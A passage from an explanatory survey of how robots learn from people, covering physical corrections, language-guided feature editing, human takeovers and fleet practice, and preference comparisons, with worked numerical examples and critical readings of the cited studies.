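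These shortcuts seem to reduce performance only slightly. In a simulated task with one unknown weight, the team compared the fast rule with a slower method that tracks the probability of each possible weight. When the simulated teacher behaved as the model assumes, the normalised regret, a measure of lost reward, was 0.62 for the fast rule and 0.55 for the slower method.

The team then tested the rule on ten people and a robot arm with seven joints. In separate tasks, the arm tilted a cup, carried it too high above the table or took it over a laptop. The researchers showed participants the desired path and asked them to make the arm follow it with as little pushing as possible. Each participant did every task twice with a robot that learned from pushes and twice with one that only yielded to them. With the learning robot, people used less force, spent less time pushing and got a result closer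 to the desired one (p < 0.0001 for each). On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of the task at 5.1, against 1.7 for the other robot.

The other robot could not learn, so it was easy to outperform, and the learning robot had only one weight to adjust in each task. More surprisingly, participants did not find the learning robot any more predictable than the other (4.7 against 4.9). One said that after a hard push "it would seem to fall into another mode". A robot that replans its whole path after a push can change its motion in parts of the path where the person never pushed it.

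### When a push changes more than the teacher meant

In the coffee example, suppose the robot starts by penalizing length with a weight of 1 and laptop exposure with a weight of 0.2, so it takes the straight path. The teacher wants the small detour and pushes the arm onto it. This increases the length by 0.2 and reduces the exposure by 0.5. With a step size of 1, the rule lowers the weight on length to 0.8 and raises the weight on exposure to 0.7.

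| Cost weights (length, exposure) | Straight | Small detour | Wide detour | Path chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the push (1, 0.2) | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.60 | Straight |
| After updating both (0.8, 0.7) | 1.50 | 1.31 | 1.28 | Wide detour |
| After updating exposure only (1, 0.7) | 1.70 | 1.55 | 1.60 | Small detour |

The robot overshoots and takes the wide detour. The teacher lengthened the path only to get around the laptop, but the rule also treats the extra length as something she wanted, which Losey and colleagues call unintended learning. If the robot updates only the feature that changed most, here exposure, it takes the path she pushed it onto.

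A step size of 0.5 would also have prevented the overshoot, but the weight on length would still have fallen, and each similar push would lower it further. The overshoot would have happened to suit the careful teacher from the earlier examples, who wants the wide detour.

Unintended changes are common with real robot arms, because a person who pushes one joint often turns another. Losey and colleagues simulated a teacher who wanted the cup closer to the table but tended to pull it towards herself as well. She had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated all its weights at once, partly to undo what it had wrongly learned about its distance from her, and during 3.56 when it updated one feature at a time. The two versions behaved identically when the simulated teacher made no errors.

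Updating one feature at a time works less well when the teacher means to correct two things at once. Suppose the arm is also holding the cup at a slant, and with a single push and twist she removes 0.5 of the laptop exposure and 0.4 of the tilt. The robot updates only the weight on exposure, so the cup may stay slanted until she corrects it again. The rule also depends on how engineers scale the features. If they measured length in centimetres and exposure as a fraction, length would nearly always change most, so Losey and colleagues normalise all features first.

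In their second user study, 12 people taught the arm with both versions. In one task, only the weight on height above the table was wrong. In the other, the weights on height and cup angle were both wrong. One-feature updates did better in the second task, even though two weights were wrong, and the final weights were closer to the correct ones (p < 0.0001). The robot picks which feature to update at every time step, so people could fix the angle and the height in quick succession. The weakness of one-feature updates should therefore matter most when a correction is brief, or when one feature always changes more than the other.

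When only the height was wrong, one-feature updates protected the weight on cup angle, which was already right, but the robot learned the height less accurately (p < 0.001). This is probably because people sometimes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, and the robot then updated the wrong weight. Participants thought they had to undo less with the one-feature robot, and it made fewer updates in the wrong direction in both tasks. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how long or how hard people pushed, so the benefit was mainly in what the robot had learned by the end.

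### Noisy pushes

The rule so far uses the same step size for every push, no matter how uncertain the robot's estimates are. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, replaced the fixed step with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a quantity from noisy measurements. The filter keeps an estimate of each weight and of its uncertainty. It takes large steps when the weights are uncertain and small ones when the corrections are noisy.

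Suppose the robot is learning a single weight, its initial uncertainty about that weight has the same variance as the noise in a correction, and raising the weight by one unit raises the feature by one unit. The first push then moves the weight by 1/2 of the difference in features, the second push by 1/3, and the third push by 1/4. If the noise variance is instead four times the variance of the initial uncertainty, the first push moves the weight by only 1/5 of the difference.

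Tracking uncertainty also helps when two features change together. Losey and O'Malley describe a laptop next to a table that the robot could cross. When the teacher pushes the arm away from the laptop, it also moves away from the table, so a robot that keeps only its best guess will avoid both. A robot that tracks uncertainty can become confident about the laptop while remaining unsure about the table. It can then start its next attempt from a position where a correction would show whether to avoid the table, or, if nobody is available to correct it, avoid the table to be safe. In Losey and O'Malley's simulations, robots that used their uncertainty learned faster.

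The filter assumes that errors scatter evenly around what the teacher meant. The simulated teacher who kept pulling the cup towards herself violates this assumption, so averaging more of her pushes would not remove the pull. Losey and O'Malley recognised the problem and also simulated biased teachers.

### Several pushes as one correction

Even without noise, a push can mislead when it is only part of a correction. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, had two robot arms carry a full grocery bag between them towards the wrong side of a table. The person could push only one arm at a time. To redirect the bag, she had to push one arm towards the other side, which squeezed or stretched the bag, and then push the second arm to restore its shape. A robot that interprets each push separately learns from the first one that she doesn't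 mind the bag being squeezed or stretched.

If the robot instead waited until she had finished and looked only at the final path, it would learn nothing during the task. The final path can also still be flawed. Because she can fix only one thing at a time, the bag may be the right shape on one stretch and the right distance from obstacles on another, but not both throughout.

Li and colleagues give the whole sequence of K pushes a score:

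D = Σ δ^(K−k) R(ξ_k) − γ Σ ‖a_k‖².

Here ξ_k is the path after push k, R is that path's reward under a candidate set of weights, and a_k is the force of that push. The factor δ makes earlier paths count for less, and γ sets the penalty for effort. The intermediate paths count because people won't accept a crushed bag just to save a push. The effort penalty counts against any reward under which some of the pushes were pointless.

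To judge a candidate set of weights, the robot scores the teacher's pushes under those weights and compares the result with the best score possible in K pushes. If a much better sequence was available, those weights probably aren't hers. In the choice model, her choice set is now every possible sequence of K pushes. Finding the best sequence is slow because it requires choosing both when and how hard to push. But the best sequence doesn't depend on what the teacher does, so the robot can compute it in advance for each candidate and update its beliefs while she pushes.

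Nine people corrected the two arms in person, five times each, and the robot had to identify the right weights among three candidates. It succeeded in 82% of cases when it considered the sequence of pushes, 53% when it used only the final path and 31% when it treated the pushes as independent. Guessing would have given 33%, so the robot learned nothing useful about the bag from independent pushes. In an online version with 15 people, the final path worked about as well as the sequence when people steered one robot, but much worse when they steered two. Considering the sequence thus seems to help in tasks where people cannot fix everything at once. However, picking one of three candidates is much easier than estimating continuous weights.

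### When people choose to push

The timing of a push may also be informative, since the teacher had been watching the robot and leaving it alone until then. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied 3,585 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it placed shapes into matching holes. The participants believed the robot was learning from them, but it followed fixed plans, some aimed slightly off target or at the wrong hole.

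Many participants waited until the robot had almost finished before correcting it. A model that used seven features of the robot's motion, such as whether it was heading straight for the goal, predicted the timing of corrections better than a model that used only the efficiency of the path. This casts some doubt on methods that assume people step in only because the robot's reward is too low. The same group had earlier found that people tend to intervene sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot seems more competent.

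The timing of a correction helped the robot infer, from the first moment of contact, where the person was taking the gripper, unless the correction came at the very end. Timing did not help after the person let go, because people usually released the gripper very close to the goal, which left almost nothing to infer.

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used 876 of these corrections, all from the first 90% of the planned motion, to learn how people value the robot's behaviour from moment to moment. One model assumed that each moment before the push was worse than the one before it. Another assumed that each point on the corrected path was better than the matching point on the robot's plan. In one set of tests, the first model's predictions of the time left until a correction were off by about 0.9 seconds on average, compared with 1.2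 for the second. The second was better at inferring the goal. Both models inferred goals about as well for people whose corrections were not in the training data, but the second predicted timing less accurately for them. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the learned values to control a robot, so it is not known whether people would then need to make fewer corrections.

### Corrections in words

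All the methods for learning weights from pushes assume that the robot already has the right features. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) points out that even methods that track their uncertainty assume this. If the coffee robot has no feature for the laptop, a push onto the small detour changes only the length of the path, so the robot lowers the weight on length from 1 to 0.8 and still takes the straight path. After five such pushes, the weight would be zero. After a sixth, it would be negative, and the robot would prefer longer paths whether or not there was a laptop on the desk.

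A teacher can supply a missing feature by hand, for example by guiding the arm through places where the feature is strong and then weak. Naming the feature is often easier. "Don't spill on the laptop" identifies the feature but doesn't specify how long a detour is acceptable. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), from a team at MIT and New York University led by Andreea Bobu, presents FLEX, a method in which a language model uses the teacher's words to choose the features, and the robot learns their weights from demonstrations by maximum entropy.

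FLEX edits the list of features in up to three steps. It first prompts the language model to judge whether the existing features can account for the correction. If they can't, the model writes code to compute a new one, such as distance to the laptop. Next, the model describes the purpose of the correction in a sentence or two and checks whether any feature is too narrow for that purpose. For example, distance to the laptop can become distance to electronic devices. Finally, the model checks each feature in turn and removes those irrelevant to the task.

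The second step depends on a written description of the scene that lists each object's properties. In the team's example, the laptop is "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic", and the phone is "lightweight", "metal" and "electronic". The language model has to infer that coffee endangers the laptop because the laptop is electronic, not because it is metal. The new code then looks up every object with that property. Co-author Nathan Dennler explains in *AI-assisted learning platform helps robots reason beyond literal commands*, a report from MIT's news office (Chu, 2026), that language models are trained on many accounts of phones and computers ruined by liquids. This knowledge helps the model choose the property, but a person or another system must still have labelled the phone as electronic.

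The team's main example also shows why correct behaviour is weak evidence that the robot has the right features. The teacher first tells the robot to go near a bowl, which she wrongly thinks is important, and then not to spill on her laptop. When the bowl later gets in the way, she tells the robot to ignore it. Next, a phone appears beside the laptop. The robot avoids both, which satisfies her, but it has no feature for the phone and misses it only because it is avoiding the laptop. She notices the problem when someone takes the laptop away. She then says "Don't spill on my phone too", and FLEX widens the feature to all electronics. In Chu's account, the first remark about the laptop is enough for the robot to avoid the phone as well. In the team's simulations, FLEX needed one or two corrections to learn the intended reward.

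### How well FLEX works

The team first tested FLEX on small grids where the robot had to avoid things such as hot appliances in a kitchen. They compared it with ALGAE, an earlier method that can only add features, and with a method that starts from a long list of features and can only remove them. In a third alternative, they asked the language model for a complete new list at once. All the methods used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Scores ranged from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best.

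| Method | A feature is missing | A feature is too narrow | A feature is irrelevant | All three faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Only adds features (ALGAE) | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Only removes features | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| New list in one go | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

As expected, each of the more limited methods did well on the fault it was built to fix. The method in the last row could in principle make every edit FLEX can, so its poor results suggest that splitting the job into small questions made the language model more reliable, though a newer model might need less splitting.

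In longer simulated tasks, a robot arm carried coffee past electronics, a lit candle past paper goods or a bowling ball past fragile dishes, and received five corrections in a row. FLEX kept its high score as the corrections accumulated, while the other methods got worse because they learned irrelevant features or rules that fitted only the latest scene.

The team also tested each step separately in 105 trials. The language model made the wrong edit in 8.6% of trials when adding features, 5.7% when widening them and 3.8% when removing them. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would involve at least one wrong edit. Because a wrong edit does not always change the robot's path, it is less harmful at first but harder for the teacher to notice.

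In all these tasks, the researchers had decided in advance that the teacher cared about a whole category of objects, such as electronics, so widening a feature was usually right. But a teacher with a waterproof phone might be annoyed by a robot that takes long detours around it, and the team acknowledges that FLEX has trouble with personal or unusual preferences. FLEX also ignores wording that indicates how much a feature matters. If a teacher says "Stay even further away from the laptop", it learns nothing from "even further", whereas methods for comparative language would use it.

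Twelve people, five of them new to robots, then typed their own corrections for FLEX, ALGAE and the method that only removes features. As in the pushing studies, the researchers set the goal and showed participants the path they wanted. Participants rated FLEX significantly higher than both alternatives for understanding what they meant, and higher than ALGAE for doing the task well. Differences in ease of use were not significant. Some of the alternatives made the arm move erratically, so for safety everyone watched a simulation. The team later combined the typed corrections with demonstrations that experts had given on a real arm, and FLEX learned the intended reward from them. But unlike people in the pushing studies, the participants never corrected a physical robot and saw it respond.

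## Taking over from the robot when it errs

When a teacher corrects a robot, she changes its estimate of what she wants, and the robot works out the new motion itself. In a takeover, she takes the controls during an attempt, steers the robot out of trouble and then gives control back. The log records her actions in situations caused by the robot's mistakes. Demonstrations rarely cover such situations, so a policy trained to imitate demonstrations has few examples to learn from there.

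### From dataset aggregation to takeovers

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell described how a cloned policy's errors can compound and proposed a remedy called dataset aggregation, or DAgger. The learner attempts the task with its current policy, and the teacher says what she would have done in each situation it reached. The learner adds her answers to all its earlier data, retrains and tries again.

This is hard for the teacher. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) points out that she has to label situations that neither she nor a good learner would ever enter. If she labels them by turning a steering wheel while the learner drives, the car doesn't respond to her, so she tends to react late and then oversteer.

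In human-gated DAgger, a version from 2019, the teacher watches the learner and takes control whenever she thinks it necessary. She can feel how the car responds, and she gives whole stretches of driving instead of scattered answers. But the method trains only on her actions while she is in control, so it discards everything the learner did on its own, including the stretches she was happy with.

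### What the teacher approves by not stepping in

Spencer and colleagues use those stretches too. They assume that a watching teacher leaves the learner alone as long as its behaviour is good enough, even if she would have done something else, and takes over as soon as it isn't. Their method, expert intervention learning, fits a cost score Q(s, a) to every action a in every state s, and the learner picks the action with the lowest score. The data impose three kinds of constraint:

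- Q(s, a) ≤ B for the learner's actions while the teacher left it alone
- Q(s, a) > B for its last actions before a takeover
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) during a takeover, where a is the teacher's action and a′ is any other.

The team set B, an arbitrary cut-off, to zero. Training penalises each violation in proportion to its size. If the coffee arm moves for 40 steps before the teacher takes the controls, the method might count the first 25 steps as good enough and the last 15 as bad, and then copy what she does next.

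The second constraint matters because a learner that only copies takeovers learns how to recover, but not how to avoid situations that require a takeover. Spencer and colleagues prove that such a learner can imitate recoveries nearly optimally and still do arbitrarily badly at avoiding the need for them. Under their assumptions, a learner could even reach good-enough behaviour from emergency stops alone, without seeing the teacher's actions.

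They tested the method on a real one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp right turn without hitting anything. One expert supervised up to 24 short drives with each method.

| Method | Expert's actions needed | All actions needed | Jerkiness of the final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Never stopped colliding (over 1,680) | Over 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| Human-gated DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
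| Expert intervention learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| The expert's own driving | – | – | 0.0114 |

Human-gated DAgger learned to avoid collisions sooner and with less help than the new method, but its policy weaved because most of its data consisted of abrupt recoveries. The new method drove almost as smoothly as the expert. In simulation it had also needed fewer expert actions than the alternatives, but on the real car it lost that advantage over human-gated DAgger. With only one car, one corner and one expert tested, the difference in smoothness is more convincing than the difference in effort because it has a simple explanation that agrees with the theory.

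The simulations also varied how readily the teacher stepped in. If she took over at the slightest error, the learner saw few mistakes and took up more of her time. If she almost never took over, the learner had little to learn from. An intermediate threshold worked best.

### When the teacher reacts late

People take over late because they get distracted, miss small errors until these add up, or wait to see whether the robot will recover. The late corrections in the shape-sorting study fit this pattern. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot that veers off its path toward a tree. If the teacher grabs the controls just before the crash, the robot learns to swerve around trees but may not learn to stay on the path. Expert intervention learning would make this worse if it counted the early drift as good enough.

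Zhu and colleagues model the teacher as adding up the learner's errors over a recent window and stepping in when the total passes a threshold. Suppose the errors in four steps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A teacher with a threshold of 0.5 takes over at the third step, when the total is 0.6, while a distracted teacher with a threshold of 0.9 waits until the fourth.

Nobody can report such a threshold exactly, so the teacher afterwards rates each takeover on a four-point scale. Level 1 means that the learner had made a minor mistake, and level 2 that it would have crashed within ten steps or was wasting a clear opportunity. Level 3 means that only immediate action could prevent failure, and level 4 that the teacher took over too late.

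The learner uses the ratings to decide which stretches of behaviour it can compare. A stretch that made even a distracted teacher take over must have been worse than one that an attentive teacher let pass. The learner can't compare a stretch that an attentive teacher interrupted with one that a distracted teacher let pass, because the distracted teacher may have missed serious errors. The method, called LfDI, learns a cost for each action from the valid pairs by applying the choice model to the total costs of the two stretches. It also adds random noise to the teacher's own actions and trains the cost to equal the size of the noise. Without this step, the learned costs were useless, and 99% of highway drives ended in failure. Finally, LfDI trains the policy to copy the teacher where she acted and to choose low-cost actions everywhere.

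Human experts supervised simulated cars in three traffic scenes. The table shows the share of drives that ended in a collision, off the road, or on the wrong side of the road.

| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 34% | 24% | 40% |
| Human-gated DAgger | 85% | 36% | 45% |
| Expert intervention learning | 100% | 30% | 44% |

LfDI also got more cars through the roundabout, 72% compared with 61% for human-gated DAgger, but no more through the intersection, where crashed vehicles often blocked the road. The large gain on the highway has several sources. The team collected over 2,200 takeovers there, more than in any other scene, and LfDI learned from unsupervised drives, treating every crash as a takeover that came too late. Without those drives, its failure rate was 50%, still far below 85%. When the team replaced the experts' own ratings with the tolerance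 level it had asked them to aim for, the failure rate was 58%.

These experts were slow partly because the team asked them to tolerate more as the policy improved, although the team reports that delays also arose unprompted. A cleaner test of delay used a simulated humanoid, a program as the teacher and datasets of equal size. Human-gated DAgger earned a reward of 4,165 when the takeovers came early, 3,714 at average delay and 3,343 when they came late. Nobody has yet tried LfDI on a physical robot.

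### Learning from success labels as well as takeovers

Both methods identify bad behaviour by the moment a person stepped in. RECAP, Physical Intelligence's method from November 2025, identifies it mainly by how each attempt ended. Amin and colleagues had raters judge attempts on several measures of quality and combined the answers into one label, success or failure. They then used the label to set a reward of −1 for each time step, 0 at the end of a success, and a large negative number at the end of a failure.

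A value function, a neural network trained on all the data for the task so far, then estimates the total reward still to come. For an attempt that is going well, this is minus the number of steps left. The *advantage* of an action compares the estimates before and after it:

A = (reward over the next 50 steps) + V(after) − V(before).

The robot acts 50 times a second, so the 50-step comparison spans one second. Suppose the value function predicts 3,000 more steps now and 2,900 a second later. The advantage is −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = 50, because the robot made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50. If instead the cup starts to slip and the later estimate is 3,400 steps, the advantage is −450.

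RECAP then trains the policy to imitate all the actions, good and bad, but adds a text input that marks each action's advantage as positive or negative. When the robot performs a task, this input is always "positive", so the policy produces the kind of action it learned to associate with progress. The team set the cut-off so that about 40% of the practice data counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, only about 10% did, because the policy trained on demonstrations already folded them reliably but slowly, and the stricter cut-off favoured fast folding.

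This way of using the advantage made a large difference. Amin and colleagues tried two established alternatives on the same data: advantage-weighted regression, which gives poor actions little weight in training, and a version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Neither improved much on the starting policy, even though the data came from running RECAP, which if anything should have helped them.

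RECAP marks every action from a takeover as positive, whatever the value function estimates. This makes sense if the experts always correct well. RECAP doesn't treat the actions just before a takeover differently from other robot actions, so it marks them as bad only if the value function detects a problem. The attempt's outcome label may not help much, because an attempt that the operator rescued can still end in success.

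The value function also relies on images from a single moment, which may not show whether a cup is steady or slipping. In *WCM*, Fei, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced it with one that uses several recent frames and also learns to predict what comes next. In simulations of unfamiliar conditions, one pretrained policy's success rate was 64.4% with their value function and 49.3% with a standard one, but another's rose only from 77.1% to 77.9%. They also report better results on a real robot, with RECAP as one of the baselines.

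### How much of RECAP's gain came from takeovers

The policy had learned from demonstrations of each task before practice, so RECAP's gains over that policy came from the new data. For most tasks, that data mixed two sources.

| Task | Attempts without takeovers | Attempts with takeovers | Tasks completed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Up 50% |
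| Assembling boxes in a factory | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | About doubled |
| Folding varied laundry | 450 | 287 | More than doubled |
| Making a double espresso | 414 | 429 | More than doubled |

The first row shows that practice with success labels alone can help. The robot already folded most T-shirts and shorts successfully, so it mainly needed to become faster. The tasks in the other rows were harder and left more room to improve, so their larger gains can't be credited to takeovers. Amin and colleagues did not train a policy on the same task with and without takeovers, which would have shown whether takeovers caused larger gains.

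In another experiment, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which it often got this wrong. After two rounds, it succeeded 97% of the time. The paper's main text attributes this to reinforcement learning without any takeovers, but the appendix lists 658 attempts with takeovers among the data collected for the experiment, so it is safer not to treat the result as evidence for practice alone.

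Amin and colleagues expect takeovers to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not find alone, but not to improve finer qualities such as speed. Taking over interrupts the motion, and even experts do it inconsistently. The robot's own practice seems better suited to improving speed, since the value function rewards every second saved.

### Practice on 96 robots

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) separates the stages more clearly, because its robots learned from takeovers first and from practice afterwards. The study used two-armed robots from the company AgiBot on five tasks. In the longest, which takes two to three minutes, the robot packs a manual, cable, charger, case and phone into a box and closes the lid.

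For each task, the team fine-tuned a pretrained policy on demonstrations, then improved it with human-gated DAgger on several robots at once. It discarded the first moments of every takeover, when people hesitate or jerk the controls, and kept takeovers only from successful attempts. RECAP marks every takeover action as positive, with no such filter.

After this, the robots practised on their own, and operators only labelled each attempt as a success or a failure. The learning method, FERT, imitates only successful attempts and uses the failures to choose which parts of the successes to emphasise. It takes up to three seconds of a failed attempt, ending a third of a second before the attempt stopped, and searches the successful attempts for the stretches with the most similar images and joint positions. The policy then trains more often on the ten best matches and the actions around them.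 If the robots keep fumbling the lid, for example, they train more on attempts in which the lid went on.

The team tested every policy 120 times per task, on two robots that had collected none of the training data. The last column gives the success rate of six people who did the tasks by remote control.

| Task | After demonstrations | After takeovers | After FERT (robots) | RECAP | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
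| Arranging flowers | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% (16) | 95.0% | 90.8% |
| Folding clothes | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% (16) | 91.7% | 82.5% |
| Charging a phone | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% (16) | 82.5% | 71.7% |
| Assembling a stool | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% (32) | 85.0% | 83.3% |
| Packaging a phone | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% (96) | 75.0% | 75.0% |

On average, takeovers raised success from 36.3% to 81.0%, and practice then raised it to 97.3%, removing 86% of the remaining failures. It probably matters that takeovers came first, because FERT can imitate only successes. A policy that packs the phone 1.7% of the time would have produced about 160 successes in the 96-robot run's 9,834 attempts.

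Collecting takeovers from more robots also did not always help much. Going from eight robots to sixteen raised success only from 65.0% to 67.5% for phone packaging and lowered it from 80.0% to 63.3% for the stool. The 79.2% in the table came from pooling takeovers from several of these runs. Yu and colleagues suggest that people may not have been able to watch so many robots closely, but they did not test this.

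Success after practice rose from 86.7% with 16 robots to 98.3% with 96. Each robot practised for the same time, so larger fleets also collected more data, and the study cannot separate the effect of more robots from that of more attempts. Practice with too little data was harmful. With eight robots, success at phone packaging fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. Imitating successes without searching for the relevant stretches was also harmful, and 16 robots reached only 64.2% that way.

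### The comparison with RECAP

Yu and colleagues started RECAP and FERT from the same policies, and RECAP did worse than FERT on all five tasks. On phone packaging, RECAP had five fewer successes in 120 trials than the policy it started from, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

The comparison is weaker evidence about the two methods than it appears in the table. For phone packaging, RECAP had a single round of training, on 458 new attempts and 978 old ones from the takeover stage, whereas FERT learned continuously from 9,834 new attempts. At the same rate of collection, eight robots would have gathered about 800 attempts, and FERT with eight robots reached 70.8%, slightly less than RECAP's 75.0%. The team also gave RECAP a separate, smaller value function for each task and skipped the pretraining with advantages that Amin and colleagues used. The results show that a large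 fleet can keep improving without new takeovers, but not that FERT would beat RECAP given the same data.

### The work that people still did

In the 96-robot run, operators labelled each completed attempt, reset the scene, watched for danger and repaired robots. All the robots stopped for an hour while the operators had lunch. During the rest of the day, an average of 65 were moving. Faults accounted for only 1.3% of robot time, so the robots probably spent most of their idle time waiting for people to reset scenes or do other tasks. This work takes less skill than steering a two-armed robot to recover from an error, but the amount of work still grows with the number of robots.

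The labels also depended on detailed written rules. In the flower task, an attempt failed if the robot moved the vase by more than 2 cm, and in three of the tasks it failed if the robot made no progress for eight seconds. Somebody had to decide in advance what counted as success, which is easier for packing a box than for many household tasks.

In the coffee example, if the label records only whether the coffee arrived, RECAP's reward favours the straight path, which passes over the laptop, because it is the shortest. The careful teacher could tell the raters to fail any attempt that passes over the laptop, and the arm would learn to take the wide detour. But the small detour would then count as a failure too, although she considers it clearly better than the straight path.

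## Preferences between robot behaviours

The teacher watches two attempts by the robot, or short clips from them, and picks the better one. She can do this even when both attempts fail. She doesn't have to control the robot, so she can teach motions she couldn't demonstrate.

### The preference loop

Researchers had trained learners on preferences since at least 2011, mostly on small problems with hand-picked features. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the idea up to neural networks. Their method runs three processes side by side:

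1. The policy makes attempts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the current reward model predicts.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from those attempts, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. She can choose a clip, call the two equal, or say that she can't compare them, in which case the system discards the pair.
3. The reward model trains on all the answers so far.

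The third process uses a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For clips A and B,

P(A ≻ B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))),

where A ≻ B means that the teacher prefers A, and R(A) is the sum of the predicted rewards over the steps of clip A. This is the choice model again, with β absorbed into the scale of the rewards. Training minimises the loss

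L = −Σ log P(chosen clip ≻ other clip),

where the sum runs over all answers and a tie counts as half a choice for each clip.

Suppose the coffee robot fixes the weight on length at 1 and starts with a penalty w of 0.2 on laptop exposure. The teacher prefers the small detour to the straight path. The difference in predicted reward, R(detour) − R(straight), is −0.2 + 0.5w, or −0.1, so the model gave her choice a probability of only 0.475 and the loss is 0.744. The derivative of the loss with respect to w is

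−(1 − 0.475) × 0.5 = −0.262.

With a step size of 1, w rises to 0.46. The model now gives her choice a probability of 0.508, the loss falls to 0.678, and a planner using the new penalty would take the small detour.

Because of the factor 1 − P, an answer to which the model already gave a high probability barely changes the weights. The rule for pushes has no such factor, so it changes the weights by the same amount however predictable the push was. A neural network makes the same calculation for all its parameters at once.

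Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. The predicted probability of any answer then stays between 5% and 95%, so one careless click cannot change the reward much.

### What the 2017 experiments found

On eight simulated robot tasks, learning from 700 human comparisons of clips for each task nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward. Contractors made most of the comparisons after reading a one- or two-sentence description of the task, taking three to five seconds for each, and a member of the team labelled two of the tasks. The team also tested a simulated teacher that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Human comparisons were typically 50% to 100% as useful as simulated ones. They were more useful than simulated ones on the four-legged robot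 task, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The team ran each task only once with human comparisons, so small differences are unreliable.

Seven Atari games needed more answers, 5,500 each. The learner improved on most of them, and on some it did as well as or better than a learner trained on the true score.

In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, for which no reward function existed. It learned to land upright and flip again after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. This shows that comparisons can specify a motion that is hard to put into a formula. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, however, so the result does not show that an untrained person could have taught the backflip.

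The questions also have to continue throughout training. When the team asked them all at the start, the reward model learned only from clips of a beginner, which can be uninformative. In Pong, the learner then sometimes avoided losing points but did not try to score, which led to very long rallies.

### Choosing which clips to compare

The answer to a question with two options gives at most one bit of information, whereas a demonstration shows what the teacher would do at every step. Bıyık therefore has the robot choose the questions expected to yield the most information. Christiano and colleagues used a cruder method, training three reward models on different samples of the answers and asking people to compare the pairs of behaviours on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks this worked less well than picking pairs at random.

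A question can have an uncertain answer without being informative. Suppose β is 2, the robot thinks its teacher is equally likely to be careful or hasty, and the robot can ask her to compare any two paths.

| Paths to compare | Uncertainty about her answer (bits) | Expected information about her reward (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight and straight | 1.00 | 0 |
| Small detour and wide detour | 0.99 | 0.13 |
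| Straight and wide detour | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Straight and small detour | 0.94 | 0.12 |

The last column is the *mutual information* between the answer and the reward:

I = H(answer) − E[H(answer | reward)].

H is uncertainty in bits, and the second term is the uncertainty about her answer that would remain if the robot knew her reward. A robot that looked only for uncertain answers would ask her to compare two identical paths and would learn nothing. A robot that maximizes mutual information asks her to compare the straight path and the wide detour, because careful and hasty teachers disagree most clearly about those.

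But a question that is informative in theory can be too hard for a person to answer. If the teacher never made mistakes, the best question would halve the range of weights that fit her answers so far. Five such answers would narrow a penalty between 0 and 2 to a range 0.06 wide. The next question might compare two paths that differ by 1 in exposure, with lengths chosen so that the paths are equally good if the penalty is in the middle of that range. The paths would then differ in value to her by at most 0.03, and with β = 2 she would pick the better one at most 52% of the time.

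Mutual information accounts for such mistakes only to the extent that the robot's model of them is accurate. The standard model assumes that her mistakes depend only on the difference in reward. It does not account for two clips looking alike on a small screen, or for a choice between a safer clip and a faster one when she has never had to decide how much speed is worth. The robot needs to learn about those trade-offs. If it overestimates her reliability, it will choose questions that are too hard for her.

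### Whether people judge the rewards or the decisions

The Bradley–Terry formula, as used in the loop, assumes that people compare clips by the total reward collected within each one, called its *partial return*. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that this assumption is often wrong. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In the second, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

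They propose that people judge a clip's *regret*, which measures how far its actions fall short of the best ones. When actions have predictable results,

regret(A) = V(start) − (R(A) + V(end)),

where V is the total reward that the best policy would collect from a given state onwards. The probability of preferring A keeps the same form, with −regret in place of R.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each step until it reaches its goal, which is five steps away. In clip A it takes two steps towards the goal, and in clip B it takes two steps in the opposite direction. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either. The regret of A is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and that of B is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret model predicts that people choose A 98% of the time. When outcomes are random, the regret model uses the expected outcome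 of each action, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even in a clip where the ticket wins.

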